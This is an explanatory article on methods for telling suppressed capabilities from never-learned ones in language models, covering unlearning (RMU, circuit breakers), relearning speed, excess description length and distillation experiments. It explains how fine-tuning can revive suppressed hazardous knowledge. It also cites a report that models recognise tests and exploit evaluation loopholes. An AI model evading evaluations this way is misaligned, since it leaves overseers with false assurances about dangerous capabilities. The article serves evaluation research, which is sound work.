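# Never-learned and learned-then-suppressed capabilities as test cases for elicitation methods

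## Why elicitation tests need models with a known training history

Companies and government institutes test large language models to find out what they can do and whether any of it is dangerous. A low score can mean, among other things, that the model never learned the capability, or that it learned the capability and later training suppressed it. Researchers can build models of both kinds. Because they already know which kind each model is, they can use these models to check methods for telling the two apart.

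Two models might each get about a quarter of the questions right on a medical exam with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. One developer removed medical text from the training data, so the model had nothing to learn medicine from. The other developer left the medical text in, then trained the model again until its medical answers were no better than guesses. Nobody could tell from the scores which model is which.

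Researchers have built both models that never learned a capability and models that learned one and then had it suppressed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, also called weights) on web text without the medical content. These models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) started with an already trained 34-billion-parameter model that answered 75.3% of a set of four-option biosecurity questions correctly, and reduced its score to 30.7%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

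### What a low score leaves open

The difference matters once somebody can train the model further. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) regard this freedom to modify as the defining problem of open-weight safety. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose weights stay private. A person judging the risk of a release therefore has to start from the model's current score and estimate what it could do after fine-tuning by someone with a given amount of data, money and skill.

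Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that bringing out a capability already inside the model may take little data and computing power, so people with few resources might manage it. If the capability is missing, whoever wants it has to supply the information through training data, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. An evaluator who mistakes a suppressed capability for an absent one will thus overestimate, perhaps by a lot, how much work it would take to put the released model to harmful use. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, but it could lead a developer to hold back a model that was fine to release.

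Fine-tuning alone doesn't settle whether a model never learned a subject or learned it and had it suppressed. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes one of the two models on medical text and its exam score rises from 25% to 60%. Donoway and colleagues point out that more data can improve the score whether the training uncovered old knowledge or added new knowledge. And if the evaluator stops after a small amount of training with no gain, a more patient attacker might have succeeded by continuing.

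Low scores have also become less reassuring. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### How capabilities get in, and how developers keep them out

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text by adjusting its parameters. Most of a model's capabilities come from this stage, including many that its developers didn't set out to produce. All later training is called post-training, which includes fine-tuning.

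Training lowers the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and one in 1,024 gives 10 bits. Pure guessing on a four-option exam therefore gives a loss of 2 bits per question.

A model's loss on the correct answer can change while its exam score stays the same. If the model raises its probability for the right option from 25% to 35% while a wrong option stays at 40%, its answer is still wrong, but the loss on the right option has dropped from 2 bits to about 1.5. For this reason, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, judge their small models by the loss on the correct answer. Two models with identical exam scores may already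 differ, so whether they perform the same depends on the measure.

In data filtering, the developer tries to keep a model from ever learning a capability by removing documents about the unwanted subject, or individual tokens within documents, before pretraining. A model pretrained on the filtered data is a *never-learned model*. Researchers call the unwanted subject the forget domain and the knowledge they want to preserve the retain domain. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain and include neighbouring biology in the retain domain. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to give a clear signal on those.

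The other methods start from a model that has already learned the subject, and they produce a *learned-then-suppressed model*. In refusal training, the most familiar of these methods, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, or shows it examples of declining, until it answers them with an apology instead of the information. This training changes the model's outputs but doesn't target the knowledge behind them, and Rathi and Radford note that users can get around it with cleverly written prompts or with fine-tuning.

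Unlearning is training after pretraining that is meant to remove knowledge of the forget domain. Li and colleagues trace the idea to privacy law, where the aim was to erase particular records from a trained model. Erasing a whole field of knowledge is a later and harder goal. The experiments repeatedly use two unlearning methods. Both act on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer.

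The first is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced and which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) counts among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU minimises a sum of two losses. Write $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ for the activations of the original model at token $t$, and $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ for those of the model in training. On forget-domain text, RMU reduces the average of

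$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction, picked once and then held fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. On other text, it reduces the average of

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

which keeps the model close to what it was. The effect of the forget loss is to drive every forget-domain token towards the same meaningless point. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that inflating the activations in earlier layers makes them hard for later layers to process.

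Circuit breaking is the second method. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed it to stop chatbots from completing harmful answers, and they present it as an extension of the approach behind RMU. It drops the fixed random target. The forget loss is instead

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\bigr),$$

the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, cut off at zero. It vanishes once the two are at right angles, so that the new activations no longer point even partly in the direction that used to carry the content. A retain loss again holds everything else in place. Zou and colleagues contrast this with refusal training, which in their account leaves the harmful internal states intact and reachable for anyone who gets past the refusal. O'Brien and colleagues later turned circuit breaking on knowledge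 of biology, which makes it an unlearning method in the sense used here.

The first RMU paper contains evidence both that unlearning methods like RMU remove knowledge and that they only block access to it. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But because the method changes only a few layers of the network, they also wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". A low exam score is consistent with either interpretation, and a failed classifier probably is too, since the knowledge could survive in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

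### Elicitation, teaching and the need for controls

*Elicitation* brings out a capability the model already has, while *teaching* uses training to give it one it lacked. Fine-tuning can do either, and Donoway and colleagues illustrate why elicitation might need very little data. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable replies, including "4" and "A simple addition problem". A model that can add may still lack information about which kind of reply the user wants, and a single worked example can supply it without teaching any arithmetic. The same example would barely help a model that cannot add.

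An *elicitation diagnostic* is a measurement meant to show whether a gain from fine-tuning came from elicitation or teaching. One candidate is the relearning cost, the amount of fine-tuning a model needs to reach a fixed level. Another, excess description length, estimates how many bits of useful information the model absorbed from its fine-tuning data. Either might seem sensible and still give wrong answers, so the diagnostics themselves need testing.

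Laboratories routinely deal with this problem by using controls. When a technician tests well water for bacteria, two extra bottles go through the same procedure. The positive control is water with a known bacterium added, and the negative control is sterile water. If the positive control comes back clean, the procedure is missing bacteria, and if the negative control comes back contaminated, it is finding bacteria that aren't there. The result for the well doesn't mean much unless both controls come out right.

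In a test of an elicitation diagnostic, the learned-then-suppressed model is the positive control for hidden capability, and the never-learned model is the negative control. If researchers fine-tune both on medicine, the diagnostic should return "elicitation" for the suppressed model and "teaching" for the one that never saw medical text. The test needs both models because a diagnostic that always returned "elicitation" would pass on the suppressed model alone. A model with a known training history that is used in this way is a *calibration case*. Released commercial models rarely qualify, because outsiders usually cannot see the pretraining data, and even the developer may not know what a model learned from trillions of tokens.

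The comparison also needs a target level of performance. Researchers set it by training an *unfiltered baseline*, a model of the same architecture that learns from all the data and has nothing suppressed. The baseline shows how good the capability would have been without any intervention. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, count how many tokens of biomedical papers each model has to train on before its loss on such papers equals the baseline's.

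Donoway and colleagues propose a different kind of control, which is to randomly shuffle the answers in the fine-tuning data so that it contains nothing worth learning. Excess description length should then be about zero, and if it is, it doesn't merely measure training effort. This check is useful, but it cannot show that excess description length separates old knowledge from new, since shuffled data contains neither.

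The comparison with the well water is imperfect. A technician who adds bacteria to a bottle knows that the bacteria are in it, but researchers who suppress a capability may not know exactly what remains in the model. If an unlearning method had destroyed the medical knowledge, the positive control would contain nothing to detect, and a diagnostic that returned "teaching" would be correct.

The negative control can also be impure. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned some basic French from scraps of French in its English training documents. A model could likewise learn some medicine if a filter lets through a few medical sentences in otherwise unrelated articles. *Forget What Comes Next* shows how much the choice of standard matters. Some unlearning benchmarks use the guessing rate as the target, 25% for four options, while others use the behaviour of a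 never-learned model, one retrained without the forget-domain data. The two models at the start both meet the guessing-rate standard on their exam, but they may differ greatly by the other standard.

### The conjecture

Fine-tuning is expected to restore a suppressed capability quickly and teach an absent one slowly. If that held reliably, an evaluator could fine-tune a model of unknown history and infer from how fast it improves whether it already had the capability.

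Several groups have arrived at versions of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who held that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so that a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task revives capabilities that seemed lost. For never-learned capabilities, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that an attacker would find it much harder to get harmful behaviour out of a model that could not learn unsafe knowledge in pretraining. Donoway and colleagues put the contrast in terms of information, with elicitation needing few bits and teaching needing many.

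Either half of the conjecture could fail on its own. A suppression method might damage the model so much that it regains the capability slowly. And a model trained on a great deal of biology but no medical text might learn medicine quickly.

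## Why stored knowledge should make relearning faster, and how to measure it

Psychologists used the speed of relearning to measure memory long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he timed himself learning lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure, which he called *savings*, as

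$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the time the first learning took and $L_t$ is the time relearning took after a delay $t$. Savings of 0 mean that relearning took as long as learning did, and savings of 1 mean that he still knew the whole list. Somebody who can no longer recite any of a list may still relearn it in half the time, which gives savings of 0.5, so the measure can reveal a memory that a recall test misses. The conjecture about suppressed capabilities applies the same idea to language models.

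Savings also grow with the amount of earlier study. Ebbinghaus needed 1,270 seconds on average to learn a set of six new lists. He needed 863 seconds if he had gone through the lists 32 times the day before, and 454 seconds if he had gone through them 64 times. Each repetition took about 40 seconds and saved about 13 seconds the next day.

With language models, $L$ has to come from a second model. Researchers can't fine-tune a suppressed model on medicine for the first time, because it already met medicine in pretraining, mixed in with everything else. The never-learned model supplies the missing number:

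$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{\text{relearning cost of the suppressed model}}{\text{relearning cost of the never-learned model}}.$$

Unlearning researchers already use the fraction on the right, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists as the Anamnesis Index. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value far below 1 suggests that information remains.

### Why a network might relearn quickly

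An early experiment shows a mechanism by which stored knowledge can speed up relearning. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network to associate 100 random ten-bit input patterns with 100 random ten-bit output patterns. After 1,300 passes through the set, the network knew every pair. They then trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old pairs, and retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the pairs they left out improved almost as much as the pairs they retrained, even when they retrained only ten.

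The pairs were random, so learning ten of them gives no information about the other ninety. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that the network stores each pair across many connections, so correcting the errors on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards the values they had when the network had learned every pair. They calculated that, in a simpler network with one linear output and random noise added to its weights, retraining on 50 of 100 pairs should initially improve performance on an omitted pair about 94% as much as on a retrained one. The benefit to omitted pairs shrinks as retraining continues.

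A never-learned network has no earlier values to return to. If the facts in a domain were as unrelated as these random pairs, improvement on facts missing from the fine-tuning data would be better evidence of stored knowledge than speed alone. But Hinton and Plaut expected more transfer between pairs that share regularities, and real medical facts do share them. A model that learns how one antibiotic works can guess something about the next, even if it never knew either.

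The calculation also assumes that the damage is random noise, equally likely to move the weights in any direction away from the old solution. The effect doesn't seem to strictly require this, since it survived in the experiment, where the damage came from learning five new pairs. But RMU and circuit breaking change the weights specifically to make forget-domain activations useless, and a developer could go further and look for changes that are hard to reverse. So the argument gives a decent reason to expect fast relearning after accidental forgetting, and a weaker one after deliberate suppression.

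### Relearn time

When researchers try to make a model unlearn particular training records, called the *forget set*, they compare the result with a model retrained without those records. Unlearning research has therefore had a version of the never-learned control from early on. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a paper on making image classifiers forget, measured *relearn time* as the number of epochs (passes through the data) before the loss on the forget set reached a fixed threshold. Models relearned quickly after the simple baseline methods but took longer after the paper's own methods, closer to the time needed by a model that had never seen the images.

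Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, tie the threshold to the original model, the one before unlearning. Write $m_k$ for the unlearned model after $k$ epochs of fine-tuning on the forget set $S_f$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. Then

$$T_{\text{relearn}}=\min\{k:\ \mathcal{L}(m_k,S_f)\le(1+\eta)\,\mathcal{L}(m_{\text{original}},S_f)\}.$$

They set $\eta=0.05$, so fine-tuning has to bring the loss to within 5% of where it started.

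In one test, Hsu and colleagues tried to make a model forget half the training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Models unlearned with NegGrad+ and with their own method, RURK, behaved almost identically. Both misclassified about 14% of the forgotten images, and both resisted about equally well when an attacker tried to work out which images had been in the training data. Yet the NegGrad+ model relearned the images in one epoch, while the RURK model had not relearned them after 30. The model retrained without the images took about 17 epochs.

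Relearn time clearly picked up something that the behavioural tests missed, but it is less clear that this was knowledge, because both unlearned models had once trained on the images. By the formula above, the RURK model's savings are below −0.7. Knowledge of the images can't be less than zero, so RURK must have made the model harder to train on them.

The retrained model was also an unusual never-learned model, because it had been trained on the other half of the class and already classified about 90% of the forgotten images correctly. In 17 epochs it had to learn a close fit to particular images rather than a new capability, so there's no reason to expect similar numbers for medicine.

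### What changes the answer

The result depends heavily on the target level. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) first used the original model's loss as the threshold, but most of their unlearned models reached it within one epoch, so it couldn't distinguish the methods. They then chose a threshold low enough to do so. Hsu and colleagues could distinguish methods with nearly the same threshold as Zhang and colleagues' first one, perhaps partly because their original model classified every forgotten CIFAR-10 image correctly. The original model in Zhang and colleagues' test scored about 88%, which is much easier to regain.

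Even the stricter threshold didn't always separate the methods. On a set of house-number photographs, the retrained model took seven epochs to reach it, and so did a model that had trained on the forget set and then had just one more epoch on the remaining data. Choosing a threshold after seeing which one separates the methods is also a concern, since a different choice might have ranked them differently.

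The choice of target loss can change the measured savings, as two invented loss curves show. Suppose a suppressed model and a never-learned model both start at a loss of 1.0 on medical questions. The suppressed model's loss falls to 0.2 after one fine-tuning example and stays at 0.1 from the second example on. The never-learned model's loss falls by 0.1 with every example and reaches 0.2 after eight. With a target of 0.9, each model needs one example, so savings are 0. With a target of 0.5, the suppressed model needs one example and the never-learned model needs five, so savings are 0.8. With a target of 0.1, the suppressed model needs two examples, and the never-learned model doesn't reach the target within eight.

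In psychology, Murre and Chessa prove that savings don't depend on the level of mastery the experimenter asks for, provided that memory strength grows in proportion to study time. They argue that this assumption was reasonable for Ebbinghaus's data. It is a poor assumption for fine-tuning, where loss often falls quickly at first and then slowly.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, changes the answer more directly. In the simplest case, a single weight with a bowl-shaped loss, training gets halfway to the best value in seven steps if each step closes 10% of the remaining distance. At a tenth of that learning rate, it takes 69 steps. Using the same rate for both models may not make the comparison fair, because one rate may not suit both. For example, RMU can inflate a model's activations, and larger activations can mean larger weight changes, so a rate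 that works well for the never-learned model might make training unstable for the suppressed one. It is fairer to tune the rate separately for each model and compare their best results, especially since a determined attacker would also tune it.

The choice of data can even reverse which model relearns faster. Hsu and colleagues repeated their test on a small version of CIFAR-10 with five classes and 200 training images in each. The RURK model relearned in 2 epochs and the retrained model in about 3.3, so RURK now appeared to leave knowledge behind. An epoch also involved much less training, since half a class is 100 images in the small set and 2,500 in the full one. Counting examples or tokens instead of epochs makes the amounts of training comparable, but researchers still have to choose which examples to use. If they fine-tune on the forget set and measure loss on the same set, the model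 can reach the target loss by memorising the examples, so a test of a capability needs questions that weren't used in fine-tuning.

Some researchers avoid a single threshold and compare whole relearning curves. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses a fixed budget of five epochs and sets the accuracy after each one beside the retrained model's. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error above its eventual best level over all $K$ steps of relearning:

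$$\text{RCD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[\Phi(\theta_k)-\Phi(\theta_{\text{best}})\bigr],$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights after $k$ steps and $\Phi$ for the error on the forget set. A model that recovers quickly gets a small sum.

Their analysis also shows how a model could relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to what it knows. For gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, they prove that the sum is at most the gap between the current and best loss multiplied by the condition number, the ratio of the loss surface's steepest curvature to its shallowest. When the condition number is large, training can be slow along the shallow directions, so two models with equal losses can have very different upper limits on their delay. Tran and Woo use the measure as a design goal, and their unlearning method adds noise to the weights to slow relearning.

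### Excess description length

Relearning cost is the amount of data a model trains on, whereas excess description length (EDL) estimates how much the model learned from that data. Donoway and colleagues derive EDL from prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding.

Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. She encodes the first answer using the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gave probability $p$ costs $-\log p$, which is the model's loss on it. Bob decodes the answer, both train their copies on it, and Alice moves on to the second. Because the copies stay identical, she never has to send any weights. For $n$ examples, with question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the whole message has length

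$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before training on example $i$. MDL is short for minimum description length.

Some of that message would be necessary even with the finished model, since it still can't predict every answer perfectly. If $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions of the same kind, that part comes to about $n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$. EDL is what remains:

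$$\text{EDL}=\text{MDL}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\bigr].$$

On a graph of loss against examples, EDL is the area between the training curve and the final test loss. It uses each example's loss from before the model trains on it, and the test questions are ones the model has never seen. Tran and Woo's sum is also an area above a floor, but it is calculated from error on the same forget set throughout, so memorising that set counts as relearning.

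The two invented curves from before are enough to work through the calculation. The losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The suppressed model's losses on eight examples are 1.0, 0.2 and then six of 0.1, which add up to 1.8. Its final test loss is 0.1, so

$$\text{EDL}=1.8-8\times0.1=1.0\ \text{nats}.$$

The never-learned model's losses run from 1.0 down to 0.3 in steps of 0.1 and add up to 5.2. With a final test loss of 0.2,

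$$\text{EDL}=5.2-8\times0.2=3.6\ \text{nats}.$$

The never-learned model improved slightly less and absorbed more than three times as much information doing it.

With fewer examples, the comparison can reverse. The table gives the EDL each model would have if training stopped after each example, using its loss on the next example as the test loss.

| Examples used | Suppressed: loss on latest example | Suppressed: EDL | Never-learned: loss on latest example | Never-learned: EDL |
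|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

For the first three examples, the never-learned model has the lower EDL because it has hardly learned anything yet. A model that doesn't improve at all has an EDL of zero. An evaluator who treated any low EDL as a sign of elicitation would therefore misjudge both cases.

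Donoway and colleagues look instead at how large EDL is relative to the improvement, and at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. They expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation and to rise for a while in teaching. The invented models fit this pattern, with EDL per example falling from 0.8 to about 0.13 nats for the suppressed model and rising from 0.1 to 0.45 nats for the never-learned one.

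### Toy models of elicitation and teaching

Invented curves can't show that real models would follow them. Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to explain what could produce curves with such shapes.

In one case, the learner already knows several rules and only has to find out which one applies. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules and a yes/no question for which only one rule gives the answer "yes". The learner gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. If "yes" turns out to be correct, the learner's loss on that answer is 3 bits, and the answer rules out the other seven rules. The learner can now answer every later question, so its EDL is 3 bits, however many questions the rule covers. A surprising yes/no answer can carry more than one bit because the one-bit limit applies only to the average over possible answers.

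This is the clearest account of why elicitation should need few examples, but it assumes that suppression left the right rule intact and easy to select. It seems to fit refusal training, where the model might be choosing between answering and declining. It's less obvious that one example could select the old behaviour in a model whose activations RMU has scrambled.

The toy model for teaching has many separate facts. Suppose there are $K$ facts, each example shows one of them at random, and seeing a fact once lowers the loss on it by $\Delta$. Collectors of picture cards know the difficulty: new cards come quickly at first, and the last few take ages. After $n$ examples, Donoway and colleagues find that

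$$\text{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 facts worth 1 nat each, EDL is only about 0.5 nats after ten examples. EDL per example rises until about 179 examples, when the learner has seen roughly 83 of the facts. Total EDL levels off at 100 nats. The learner needs about 519 examples on average to see every fact.

The formula doesn't account for the effect that Hinton and Plaut found. In the toy model, a fact stays unknown until an example shows it, but their network recovered pairs that it wasn't being retrained on. If suppressed knowledge comes back in that way, the suppressed model can recover most facts without seeing examples of them, which could produce a large difference in EDL. If the facts are related, a never-learned model could also learn some of them without examples, and the difference would shrink.

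EDL also depends on the choice of test questions. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by 1 bit on 5% of them, its average test loss falls by only 0.05 bits. EDL could then be small even though the model had mastered a narrow topic. An evaluator worried about one dangerous procedure would therefore need test questions about that procedure.

Learning the answer format can make teaching look like elicitation. A model may lose points because it answers in a paragraph when the exam requires a letter, and it can learn to give a letter from very few examples. Suppose the never-learned model in the table also starts with 2 nats of extra loss from using the wrong format, and the first example removes it. EDL per example then starts at 2.1 nats and falls to about 0.68 by the sixth example before it begins to rise. Someone who stopped at six examples would see the steady fall that is supposed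 to indicate elicitation, even though the model knew no medicine.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand. As a similar precaution, Ebbinghaus practised learning nonsense syllables for a long time before he began to measure, because practice makes people better at learning any list of them.

### Dependence on the training algorithm

EDL depends on the model, the dataset and the training method, so changing the training method can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose researchers fine-tune the suppressed model at a much lower learning rate, so that its loss falls by only 0.05 from one example to the next, from 1.0 on the first to 0.65 on the eighth. They then keep training on the same examples until its test loss is 0.1. The first-pass losses add up to 6.6, and EDL is 5.8 nats. The suppressed model reaches the same final performance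 as before, but its EDL is now higher than the never-learned model's was at its own learning rate.

Batch size can have the same effect. Models usually train on several examples at once, and EDL then counts each example's loss from before the update. If all eight examples go into one batch, both models have a loss of 1.0 on every example. Assuming further passes bring the models to the same test losses as before, EDL is 7.2 nats for the suppressed model and 6.4 for the never-learned one. When one or two examples are enough to restore a capability, large batches hide the fast relearning that the evaluator wants to measure.

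Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as desirable, since training procedures differ in how efficiently they use data. They advise keeping the procedure fixed or varying it deliberately. Varying it seems safer for calibration cases, because a fixed procedure may suit one training history better than the other. A single run gives only an estimate of EDL, and the estimate varies with the examples drawn and their order, so small datasets need repeated runs.

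Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. High learning rates or training for too long on a small dataset can break that condition. If the never-learned model memorised its eight examples and ended with a test loss of 0.8, its EDL would be 5.2 − 6.4 = −1.2 nats, which can't be an amount of information absorbed. They also prove that, with enough data, EDL per example approaches the value that the best possible model would give, provided that training finds such a model. They don't claim a rate at which this happens for neural networks, so an evaluator can't use the theorem to work out how many examples are enough.

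The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on correct answers, and leaves reinforcement learning for later work. EDL measures only how much predictions improved, so two models can have the same EDL through different internal mechanisms, and one of them may be relying on superficial patterns in the questions.

The largest gap is the lack of proof that training history determines the curve in a real network. A network that learned medicine and then had it suppressed has not been proved to produce the falling curve, nor has one that never saw medical text been proved to produce the rising one. The toy models show that the falling curve would follow if suppression left usable rules behind, and that the rising curve would follow if teaching meant collecting separate facts. Donoway and colleagues report testing the predicted curves on language models in a companion paper,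 but finding out whether a particular suppression method leaves usable rules behind requires experiments on models with known training histories.

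## Small-model experiments that match behaviour and vary only the history

A suppressed model and a never-learned model usually differ in their outputs on the forget domain as well as in their history, and they often start relearning from different losses. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) removed those differences by training a model that knew Korean to behave like one that had never learned it, then measured how fast each model learned Korean.

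The experiments used small models so that they could be trained from scratch with full control over their training data. In the language experiment, a *reference model* with 100 million parameters was trained on about a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean. An *oracle* with the same architecture was trained only on the English. English is the retain domain and Korean is the forget domain, so the oracle is a never-learned model.

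The arithmetic experiment used models with about 300 million parameters. Addition and subtraction were the retain domain, and multiplication and division were the forget domain. Lee and colleagues generated the questions, some as equations and some as short word problems. The numbers went up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division, and every division had a whole-number answer. The reference model trained on all four operations mixed with English text. The oracle trained on addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of the missing questions. Both trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens, after which the reference model answered about 87% of questions correctly in each domain.

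The arithmetic oracle may not have been perfectly ignorant. Its English came from a collection of educational web pages, which probably contains some multiplication.

### Oracle matching

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In ordinary pretraining a model learns from the token that actually came next, whereas a student learns from the probabilities its teacher gave to every possible next token. Lee and colleagues used the oracle as the teacher and measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

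$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the oracle's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every token.

One student was the reference model, which could already predict Korean well and had to learn to predict it as badly as the oracle did. The other was a new network with random weights. Both trained on the same mix of English and Korean, or of English and arithmetic, and the divergence fell close to zero for both. After training, the first student is called the *former reference model* and the second the *fresh copy*.

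The fresh copy received Korean text as input during this stage, but it was trained to match the oracle's uninformed predictions of the next token, not the actual next token.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the former reference model, the fresh copy and the oracle on the forget domain for 500 steps. For Korean this came to about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean that the reference model was pretrained on. For arithmetic it was about 2 million tokens, in a mix of one part multiplication and division to three parts English. They repeated every run at ten learning rates, the highest a thousand times the lowest, and measured performance every five steps, each time taking the best result across the learning rates. This largely addresses the concern that a single learning rate might suit one model better than another.

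In both experiments, the former reference model relearned much faster than the oracle at every learning rate (savings well above 0). The fresh copy relearned about as fast as the oracle (savings near 0).

One of the paper's researchers mentioned in an online discussion that the arithmetic oracle also learned under this fine-tuning, reaching 50% performance. An evaluator who asked only whether a model could reach 40% within 500 steps would therefore have put the oracle and the former reference model in the same category. The difference shows only in how quickly they reach 40%.

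### What follows from matched outputs

The models shared an architecture, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same data with the same procedure, so the large difference in speed has to come from the starting weights. Testing the models on more text of the same kind, however much, would have revealed almost no difference in their outputs. Lee and colleagues write in the published abstract that training can drastically change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

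Oracle matching is the cleanest way to compare a suppressed model with a never-learned one. In most comparisons, one model may learn faster because it starts with a lower loss or has already learned the answer format. The former reference model starts with nearly the same outputs as the oracle, so it has neither advantage.

A divergence near zero can still hide differences in the outputs. Suppose the oracle gives the correct Korean token a probability of one in a million and a student gives it one in ten thousand. If they otherwise agree, the KL divergence is only about 0.0001 nats. But the loss on the correct token is 13.8 nats for the oracle and 9.2 for the student, so the student starts relearning with a large advantage. It's therefore worth comparing the models' losses on Korean before relearning, as well as their divergence from the oracle.

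The match also covers only the kind of text the students trained on. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether unusual prompts could get Korean out of the former reference model without fine-tuning.

### Could a better starting point explain the speed?

The difference in speeds is stronger evidence that the models' weights differ than that the former reference model still stores Korean. That model also had more training than the other two, and longer or more varied training might make any new language easier to learn.

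| Model | Ordinary pretraining | Copying the oracle | Ever trained to predict real Korean text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | None | No |
| Fresh copy | None | One pass through English and Korean text | No |
| Former reference model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | One pass through English and Korean text | Yes |

Two comparisons are evidence against the amount of training as the main explanation. The fresh copy was trained on more text than the oracle, because its text included both languages, yet it relearned at about the same rate. In the arithmetic experiment, the reference model and the oracle had equal amounts of pretraining, and the gap still appeared. Neither comparison is decisive, because the former reference model went through pretraining and then the copying stage, while each of the other models went through only one of these.

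Variety is harder to rule out, because a model that has learned two languages may have developed features that help with a third. To check this, researchers could pretrain another model on English and Japanese, train it to copy the English-only oracle, and then fine-tune it on Korean. If it learned Korean as fast as the former reference model did, that model's speed would be weak evidence that it had retained Korean. The new model would probably learn faster than the oracle but slower than the former reference model. Its speed would probably be closer to the oracle's if the second language were French, whose grammar is less like Korean's. Lee and colleagues didn't run this kind of control.

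The arithmetic setting would allow a more direct test. With numbers up to 20, there are only 400 multiplications and 400 matching divisions, so the held-out questions mostly repeat calculations from the training questions. Researchers could fine-tune on half of the multiplication table and test on the other half, as Hinton and Plaut did when they retrained their network on some pairs and tested it on the rest. The oracle would also improve on the omitted products, because multiplication is regular. But if the former reference model improved on them far more than the oracle did, the difference would be hard to explain without stored products.

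The difference between recovering old knowledge and learning something new quickly may not matter to someone estimating how much work an attacker would need, since the model acquires the capability quickly either way. It does matter for calibration cases, where an evaluator could mistake fast new learning for old knowledge.

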